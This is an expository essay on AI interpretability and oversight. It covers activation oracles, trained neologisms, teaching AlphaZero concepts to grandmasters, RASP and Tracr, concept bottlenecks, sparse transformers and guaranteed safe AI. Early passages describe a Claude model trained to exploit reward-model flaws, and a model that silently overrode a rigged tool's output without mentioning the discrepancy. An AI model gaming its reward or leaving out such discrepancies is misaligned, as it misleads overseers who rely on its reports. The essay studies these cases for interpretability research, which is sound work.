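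Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, trained secret words into models and asked four oracles to find them. The numerical confidence an oracle gave was not a useful guide to whether its answer was right. Asking the oracle twenty times and counting how often its answers agreed was a much better guide. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one, but an investigator often doesn't know the possibilities.

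Even a correct answer can be weak evidence. In one experiment in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers looked for traces of particular words in the activations of specially trained models. The method was unusually good at finding "book", but the word also appeared in 40% of its descriptions of one set of models unrelated to books. Different tools can also disagree. When *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an oracle and a natural language autoencoder to the same activations, the two accounts shared only a minority of their concepts.

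Despite these errors, the sentences did better than features at the task that defenders of sparse autoencoders think suits them best. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as that system's preference for recipes containing chocolate. The agent could find the idea that connected the model's quirks when it used the sentences, even without seeing the training data, but with a sparse autoencoder it found only features for individual quirks, such as the chocolate.

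Describing each set of activations takes hundreds of words of output, so it is impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens in full. The descriptions also have the limitation that Wolfram saw in the vocabulary of programming languages. They show what information is present at one point, but not the process that produced it or what the model does with it next.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore combined the descriptions with an attribution graph to investigate an odd answer. They had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was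 still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, that feature outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output.

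## New words for concepts that machines have and people lack

When researchers label a feature or a neuron, they choose words they already know, such as "Texas". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this limits what people can learn about AI. They propose new words, or neologisms, both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack.

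### The case for neologisms

The argument for new words starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suspect that AlphaGo had learned a general pattern that no human player knew. They also expect that concepts people and machines seem to share will turn out to differ on closer inspection. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That name may lead people to assume that the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment, while a new name would remind them to check.

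On this view, understanding and controlling AI are both communication problems. People need a way to refer to a machine's concepts and a way to convey their own when they give instructions. People coin words for ideas they often need, such as "doomscrolling". They can then combine these with other words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A useful word also needs a suitable level of abstraction. Hardly anyone would use a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and "thing" is too broad to convey much. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim compare the word for the chairs to a complete list of a network's calculations, and "thing" to a description of only its inputs and outputs. The concept must also be within the learner's reach. They call this proximity, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

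Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language could perhaps describe any concept, though at length, so the title of their paper, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", goes further than their argument supports. People would then lack only a short name for the concept, and they already coin such names. Interpretability researchers, for example, introduced "superposition" and "absorption" by explaining them in existing words. But somebody must understand a concept well enough to define it before they can introduce a name this way, so the hard cases are concepts that a machine uses and nobody can define.

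A new word can succeed in three ways: people can use it to control a model, learn to apply it correctly, or use it to reason about new cases. The chess term "fork", for an attack on two pieces at once, succeeds in all three. Someone could ask a chess program for a fork without knowing what one is. A beginner who has seen a few examples can recognise new ones. A better player knows that a fork usually wins a piece because the opponent can move only one of the two, and can work out that the fork may fail if one of the attacked pieces can move away and give check. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count a word as successful if people can communicate something useful with it, and their experiments mainly measure control.

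### Training a word into a model

A language model stores each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new token, copy its starting embedding from an existing word, and put it in prompts. For each prompt, they supply one answer that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding to make the fitting answer more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the other answer. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent.

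To test their first word, which was about length, they asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for answers of 400–600 words or 600–1,000 words. When they asked in plain English, the model never met either target. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a word trained on 700 instructions, many more answers did. Some of the extra length was padding. For example, one tiramisu recipe reached its target partly by adding a troubleshooting list, which warned that without enough espresso the coffee base would not be "strong enough to set properly".

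Another word was meant to make answers more varied. In a test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, and within 40 guesses more than 99% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so it finds the number within 100 guesses only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses became much more varied and its success rate rose sharply.

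Both of these words convey a human concept to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to people, the researchers had Gemma write seven answers to each of 50 instructions and rate them from 1 to 5. They then trained a word to stand for whatever separated the highest-rated answers from the lowest. Gemma rated its own answers 3.8 on average when prompted for extremely "good" ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when prompted for extremely "not good" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", it refused on safety grounds. This reflects Gemma's ratings, which were often lowest for refusals. People can state that finding with the ordinary word "refusal", and could have learned it by reading the ratings.

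*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. On average, a word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples, though the word for long answers moved it only 36%. The word for one-sentence answers cut the typical answer from 43 sentences to about two.

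They also trained words for more complex concepts, such as working islands into every answer. When asked how to get promoted, the model might begin by describing someone "surrounded by water with no way to get to the promotion mainland". For four of the five complex concepts, the new word worked about as well as a plain English description, so its main advantage was that it was shorter.

One of their words stood for a concept that people lack. The researchers used it to request answers that would be more probable under a stronger model, Gemini, than a reference answer. With the new word, 67% of answers met this condition, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. Combining it with words for "short" and "containing more numbers" also worked, though less reliably. This is good evidence that the word can control the model's answers, but nobody tested whether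 people could learn to recognise such answers or explain what they have in common.

### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma can also describe the new words, although its training included only examples of their use. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such answers show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". It also suggested one-word synonyms. To get a single description of each word, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had Gemma answer a questionnaire about the word and a stronger model condense the answers. They then put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

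The table gives results for four of the seven concepts. A score of 100% means the model matched the training examples, and 0% means its behaviour didn't change.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |

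The long descriptions averaged 83% across all seven concepts, but a high score does not mean that a description explains the word well. The highest-scoring description is for a word trained on deliberately incorrect answers. It consists of instructions to be confused or unhelpful, answer with random words, and leave sentences unfinished, with no mention of giving false information. The description passes the test because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer, but a person who read it would get the wrong idea of the word.

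Some of the synonyms seem to come from a new word's starting numbers rather than its training. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

In an informal experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on models but makes little sense to people. Both models come from Google, so they may have acquired the association from similar training.

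Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that models sometimes invent words of their own when asked about a neologism, which leaves a person with two unknown words instead of one. The study also found that neologisms steered a model better than low-rank adaptation, a common method that adds a small set of trainable weights. Both methods used the same data and training settings, but those settings may have suited one method better than the other.

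### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

None of these experiments tested whether people had learned anything. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) did, with some of the world's best chess players as pupils. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero's concepts therefore differ only partly from people's, and Schut's team had to search for the ones that people lack.

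AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and evaluating the resulting positions with a neural network. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something, favouring directions that involve few units. They concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these positions were likely to involve ideas learned late in training.

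This produced many candidates, but fewer than 2% survived two filters. The researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving it. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns in the activations from AlphaZero's own games reproduced it better than patterns in the activations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

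The pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

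| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

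A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by having other players study random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made this comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept.

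One puzzle shows what a grandmaster might have learned. The grandmaster chose to place White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a more exposed square, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so in one later line White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

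Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected the correct pawn advance because Black could try to keep the extra material. The earlier version of the paper also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They evidently saw the new idea but did not trust it over their usual principles.

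The researchers gave the players no names for the concepts and relied on the players' ability to generalise from examples. The results therefore suggest that people can learn some machine concepts, but not that naming them helps. Schut and colleagues think a truly new concept may need a new term. Their description of the concept involving the bishop, which includes the phrase "exploit tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses", would fit a lot of ordinary chess.

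### The space between named concepts

*Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (Wolfram, 2023) illustrates how many concepts might have no name. Wolfram experimented with a program that turns descriptions into images and represents "a cat in a party hat" as a single point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Nearby points also produce recognisable cats, points further out produce distorted ones, and points beyond those produce images that nobody would connect with a cat. Wolfram calls the recognisable region "cat island" and the vast area between such islands "interconcept space". The images in interconcept space share the statistical regularities of human pictures but show nothing that people have a word for.

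Wolfram estimates that each island takes up about one part in 10⁶⁰⁰ of the whole 2304-dimensional space. Volume is a misleading measure in so many dimensions, because even a region 55% as wide as the whole space in every direction would take up only about one part in 10⁶⁰⁰ of it (0.55²³⁰⁴). The estimate therefore doesn't show that people have named only a tiny share of what is worth naming.

An image without a name isn't necessarily an example of a missing concept. Many of Wolfram's images are just textures, and he gives no evidence that grouping them would help anyone do anything. Schut and colleagues count something as a concept only if it helps a learner with a task. By that stricter standard, most of interconcept space might be empty, though their chess study suggests that people lack words for some useful concepts.

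Some of these concepts may take too long to learn. AlphaZero can defend complicated positions by calculating far more than a person can, and its training doesn't reward it for winning quickly, so a grandmaster could understand one of its plans and still be right to avoid it in a timed game. Even the concepts that passed the filters were hard for some of the world's strongest players, and most people who need to understand AI systems will be further from the machine's level than these players were.

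There may also be too many of these concepts to name, as Wolfram's guess about a power law implies. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems become more capable. A trained word's embedding is specific to one model, so developers would have to retrain the word for each new model and check that it still meant the same thing.

### Reasoning with a new word

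The puzzle with the bishop suggests that people may sometimes need only to see where a familiar concept applies. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess language that the move provokes the pawn, which makes one of Black's natural plans less effective and gives White's pawns a "hook" to attack. The grandmaster already had all the ideas needed to reason about the position, but had not thought of applying them there.

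Schut and colleagues suspect that this is common. Human players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and these principles affect which ideas they consider. AlphaZero never learned these principles. It gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If this is the main difference, a useful new word would name a kind of position in which a familiar idea unexpectedly works.

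To test whether such a word helps people reason, researchers could use the same puzzles to teach a concept to two groups of chess players, naming it for only one group. They could then alter the positions, for instance by moving the pawn in front of Black's king, and ask both groups which changes would make the plan fail.

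## Languages and networks designed to be readable

Chess players can add a new word to a language they already share, but the designer of a programming language has to choose hundreds of words that work together. If people could design such a vocabulary for pure mathematics, or for what happens inside a neural network, they could make systems readable from the start instead of trying to explain them afterwards.

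### Choosing primitives

Wolfram designs the Wolfram Language by looking for pieces of computation that people keep needing and naming each one. The software handles details such as the choice of algorithm. In *Computational Knowledge and the Future of Pure Mathematics*, Wolfram (2014) calls language design "the hardest intellectual activity I know". One difficulty is that the most common operations need short symbols such as +, but a language can also have too many symbols. Most other operations get names made of ordinary words, such as MatrixRank, so that a reader can guess roughly what they do.

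Wolfram proposed extending the language to cover pure mathematics. It could already represent equations and geometric figures, but not abstract semigroups or many other structures mathematicians study. He guessed that the extension would need a few tens of thousands of named objects and fewer than a thousand new functions, in addition to about 5,000 existing functions. A mathematician could then type "let F be a field", add some conditions, and get back a report of interesting theorems about F. Wolfram also wanted to translate the roughly 5 million theorems in published papers into the extended language, and hoped that mathematicians would come to think in it.

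One precise language can probably cover most of pure mathematics, since Lean's library already holds nearly 300,000 theorems. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also written in Lean, and most of it is not readable. People can read the theorems it proves because they are stated in terms that people chose, but those terms did not make the millions of lines in between readable. Wolfram had met a similar problem with programs. A well-written program can explain an idea clearly, but in decades of experiments he never found a satisfactory way to summarise what a program does as it runs.

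### Step-by-step solutions

One of Wolfram's products, the website Wolfram|Alpha, does explain its answers. Students who ask it for an integral can also ask to see the steps. For the integral of 2x cos(x²), a textbook solution would substitute u for x², which leaves the integral of cos u. That integral is sin u, so the answer is sin(x²).

The software finds its answers using general methods that involve too many mechanical steps to be worth showing. Separate algorithms then look for steps that use techniques students learn, such as substitution. Wolfram reports that finding good steps is much harder than computing the integral.

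The steps show why the answer is correct, and a student can reuse the substitution on other problems. But they don't describe what the software did. If its general method had a flaw, a student could read thousands of these solutions without learning what it was. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly explained its addition by describing carrying the 1, which isn't how it had computed the sum.

This hardly matters for an integral, because the steps prove the answer, but there is no such proof that a photograph shows a boat. Someone who wants to know when an image-recognition network will fail needs an account of what the network does.

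### RASP

A language for describing networks needs primitives that match a network's own operations. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language for transformers. Each RASP program turns one sequence into another of the same length. Some operations change each item separately, as a transformer's MLPs do, while others move information between positions, as attention does. "select" compares every item with every other and marks the pairs that pass a test. For each item, "aggregate" then averages the items it was paired with, and "selector_width" counts them.

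Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give a four-line program that sorts numbers. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)     mark the numbers smaller than this one
place   = selector_width(smaller)       count them
source  = select(place, indices, ==)    find the number that belongs in this place
sorted  = aggregate(source, tokens)     copy it here
```

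For the input 7, 3, 5, the first two lines work like this:

```
                 7   3   5    count
smaller than 7   .   x   x      2
smaller than 3   .   .   .      0
smaller than 5   .   x   .      1
```

If places are numbered from 0, the 7 belongs in place 2, the 3 in place 0 and the 5 in place 1. The last two lines move the numbers to those places, giving 3, 5, 7. The 15-instruction sorting program looked up the same counts, 2, 0 and 1, in its table for this input. This program calculates them, so it can sort a list of any length.

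A reader who follows the program can also see that it will fail when two numbers are equal. For 5, 5, 3 the counts are 1, 1 and 0, so the program assigns both 5s to place 1 and nothing to place 2. Lindner and colleagues fix this by first adding a tiny amount to each number, depending on its position, so that no two are equal.

RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. So the program also shows how many rounds of attention a transformer needs to run it, in this case two. But people can only write RASP programs for tasks they know how to program, and Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

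### Turning programs into networks

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, converts RASP programs into transformers without training. It lists the values that each variable can take, translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP, arranges these in layers, and fills in the weights. Each variable is stored in separate dimensions of the residual stream.

Researchers can use these networks to check interpretability tools because they already know the right explanation. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the original program from a compiled network's weights. It recovered more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues say that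 a tool should at least work on compiled networks, but that this is not enough to validate it.

Even a little training can make a compiled network's labels wrong. Lindner and colleagues trained a version of the sorting network with fewer dimensions to match the original's final answer and its output at every layer. The smaller network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs didn't match the original's. Tracr had used a separate dimension for each possible place in the list, while the smaller network seemed to store the place as the size of a single number, so the original labels no longer described it correctly.

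### Networks trained to become programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) tried to learn readable programs from examples. They restricted a transformer so that each attention head reads particular named variables, applies a definite matching rule and stores the result in a new variable. After training, software converts the network into Python code that does exactly the same thing.

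On inputs of up to 8 or 16 symbols, the method reached at least 99% accuracy on five of seven simple tasks, including sorting and reversing a sequence. It did slightly better than an ordinary transformer at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. It did worse than an ordinary transformer on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

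The programs can also be hard to understand. One that sorts lists of up to eight symbols takes about 300 lines. The four-line program counts smaller numbers, but this one combines many rules of thumb. For example, one attention head looks for a 1 or a 4. If it finds a 1, it makes 1 a more likely answer for the first two places, and if it finds a 4, it makes 4 more likely for the third to sixth. A reader can follow every line but would learn little about how to sort a longer list.

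Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* that the usual scores also make these programs look better than they are. The scores count each symbol of an answer separately, so a program can score well while getting few whole answers right.

| Task | Correct symbols | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Counting how often each symbol appears | 100% | 100% |
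| Ranking symbols by how often they appear | 83% | 16% |
| Addition | 75% | 3% |

Even the perfect score for counting was misleading, because it came from a sample of inputs. Given seven 4s, the program answered six. Reading the code showed that the program counts seven correctly, but 7 was not among its possible answers because no training example had needed it. This led Lee and colleagues directly to a fix. They added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, all of which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

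Reading the code helped less with ranking. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but when scoring candidates for second place, it multiplied this count by learned weights that lowered the score of 3 by 8.6 points and the score of 4 by only 1.4. Without this step, 3 would have been narrowly ahead. Lee and colleagues identified the calculation that caused the mistake, but they did not recover a ranking method from the code as a whole. After they changed the training data and enlarged the model, the new program got the same input wrong in a different way.

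### Translating trained networks into programs

Ordinary transformers can sometimes be translated into readable programs too. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a restricted version of RASP to study which tasks transformers learn well. It conjectured that if a task has a short program in this language, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested whether such networks contain short programs.

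The method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. It then removes everything that has little effect on the output and replaces tables of weights with simple named operations where possible. It accepts the resulting program if it gives the same output as the network for at least 90% of inputs.

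For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation had 16,201,616 lines and the final program had three. The final program counts each character and uses the counts as scores. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes the reduction less remarkable. A one-layer network for the same task started with 56 lines and also ended up with three.

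Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some networks handled the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The method could translate networks for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed on every network that did not handle the longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues think those networks probably contain no short program.

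The extracted sorting program differs from both earlier ones. It produces the sorted list one number at a time, each time choosing the smallest number that is larger than the last. This method is easy to understand and reuse. But the number of lines understates how much a reader has to take in, because one line contains a large table of weights and another contains a function that the researchers interpreted by examining its output on a few sample inputs.

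Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks. For example, their program for copying a string finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads that do this in real language models.

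### Concept bottlenecks

Designers can also choose the concepts a network uses and let training determine how it uses them. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates whether each concept on a list is present, and a second part uses only those estimates to give the answer. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include black wings and medium size, and the answer would be the species. People can correct the estimates; if the model misses bone spurs on an X-ray, a radiologist can set that concept to "yes" and the model will recompute its answer.

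The estimates can carry more information than their labels suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the first part of the network gives "black wings" a value of 0.97 for one species and 0.91 for the other. Both values mean yes, but the second part can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes models that reach high accuracy even when the concepts are unrelated to the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage is weaker when every concept has to be a yes or no, but still happens.

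Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make a model less accurate, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. That paper tests for leakage by predicting the answers twice, once from the model's concept estimates and once from the true concept labels. If the estimates work better, they must contain information that the labels don't. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in its own design, but strong leakage in another that passes on continuous values.

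Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless information about scales gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to use the extra information but still respond properly when people correct the concepts.

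This is a good argument for models whose users mainly want accurate answers that they can correct. It is weaker for people who want to know why the model gave an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. But leakage lets the second part of the model use information beyond the listed concepts, and a reader can't tell how much of the answer came from that information.

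### A language model with 33,000 concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. To get a long enough list, they used software to extract descriptive tags from millions of documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. The software then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

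Steerling-8B has a concept layer between an otherwise fairly ordinary transformer and the final output. For every word the model might produce, the score is a simple sum:

```
score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + ... + remainder
```

Because the sum is exact, a user can predict exactly how removing a concept will change the score. But a concept's name can be misleading even when the arithmetic is correct. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" whose value also carries hidden information about gender. The sum also doesn't show how the transformer determined which concepts were present, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

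The concept layer seems to reduce performance only slightly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computation, and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. By their measures, larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, but those models had 2 to 16 times as much training, so the gap can't be attributed to the concept layer alone.

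### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole computation easier to follow. They trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code, and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

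To test whether this helped, they chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

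Another circuit decides whether to end a list with one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail for long lists. In a simplified version, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation passed a demanding test, because the researchers used it to predict an error they had not seen before.

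These were among the easiest cases, because Gao and colleagues picked circuits that looked simple for close study and spent about a day on each. The models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones.

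They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one in order to study the ordinary one, using simple maps to translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

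### The cost of readability

Steerling-8B needs far less compute than a sparse model, partly because its designers made much less of it readable. A user can read the last step, but the transformer that feeds into it is as hard to follow as any other. Gao and colleagues restricted every weight in their sparse model, which let them trace a few computations from beginning to end.

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from training methods, though, and might be reduced. For many of the tasks on which Transformer Programs do badly, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program by hand under the same restrictions, but training failed to find it. During training, each head can use a blend of several variables, but by the end it must use only one. Lee and colleagues found that a model for addition got 90.5% of answers completely right while it could still blend variables, but the program extracted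 from it got only 14.2% right.

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and found that readability did not reduce performance. All the networks they could translate worked on longer inputs, as did some they could not translate. However, the tasks all had short solutions, and predicting text probably has none.

### Whether parts keep their meaning

Programmers know that an operation such as "select" will do the same thing in a program of four lines or 4,000, because the language fixes its definition. The neurons and weights that training produces have no such fixed meaning. In the circuit for quotation marks, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. The others may serve different purposes in other text.

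Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights each have one meaning across all kinds of text. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else repaired at most 25%, and the rule worked reliably on new text.

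About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, and about 10% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. About a quarter of the weights that mattered most in the sparse models passed. So sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, but most of them have no short description that holds everywhere. Some of these weights may have several functions, and others may have a single function that the language model failed to describe.

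A rule that passes predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule separately, so it is still unclear whether anyone could combine thousands of them to predict what a model will write.

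## What oversight of AI systems needs from explanations

People who oversee AI systems can sometimes do without an explanation of a model's internals. If a model's output comes with a formal proof, they can have software check the proof and then use the result, as mathematicians already do with some computer-checked proofs. They still have to understand the statement being proved, and for practical tasks that statement is often harder to write than it looks.

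### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose we ask an AI system for a program that clears duplicate files out of a folder, with a proof that the program meets this specification:

```
1. Afterwards, no two files in the folder have the same contents.
2. Every file in the folder afterwards was there before.
```

A program that deletes every file meets both conditions, because an empty folder contains no duplicates and no new files. The proof would be short and correct, and a proof assistant would accept it. We can repair the specification with a third line:

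```
3. Whatever contents a file had before, some file still has afterwards.
```

Now the program has to keep exactly one copy of everything. But suppose the folder holds the same photograph under two names, holiday.jpg and cover.jpg, and a website displays cover.jpg. The program may delete cover.jpg and break the website, and its proof will still be correct, because the three conditions cover only the folder. A reader can check them in a few seconds, but only someone who knows what the folder is for will notice what they leave out.

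### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proofs about AI systems that act in the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes the effects of each action the AI might take, so in our example it would include the website. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the modeled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

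The guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI itself, but people have to understand the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can read ranks near the bottom, below a causal model that experts have fully audited. They rank specifications similarly, placing a rule in ordinary English that a black-box AI interprets below a formal one whose every part a person has checked.

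Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, the AI will stay within its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

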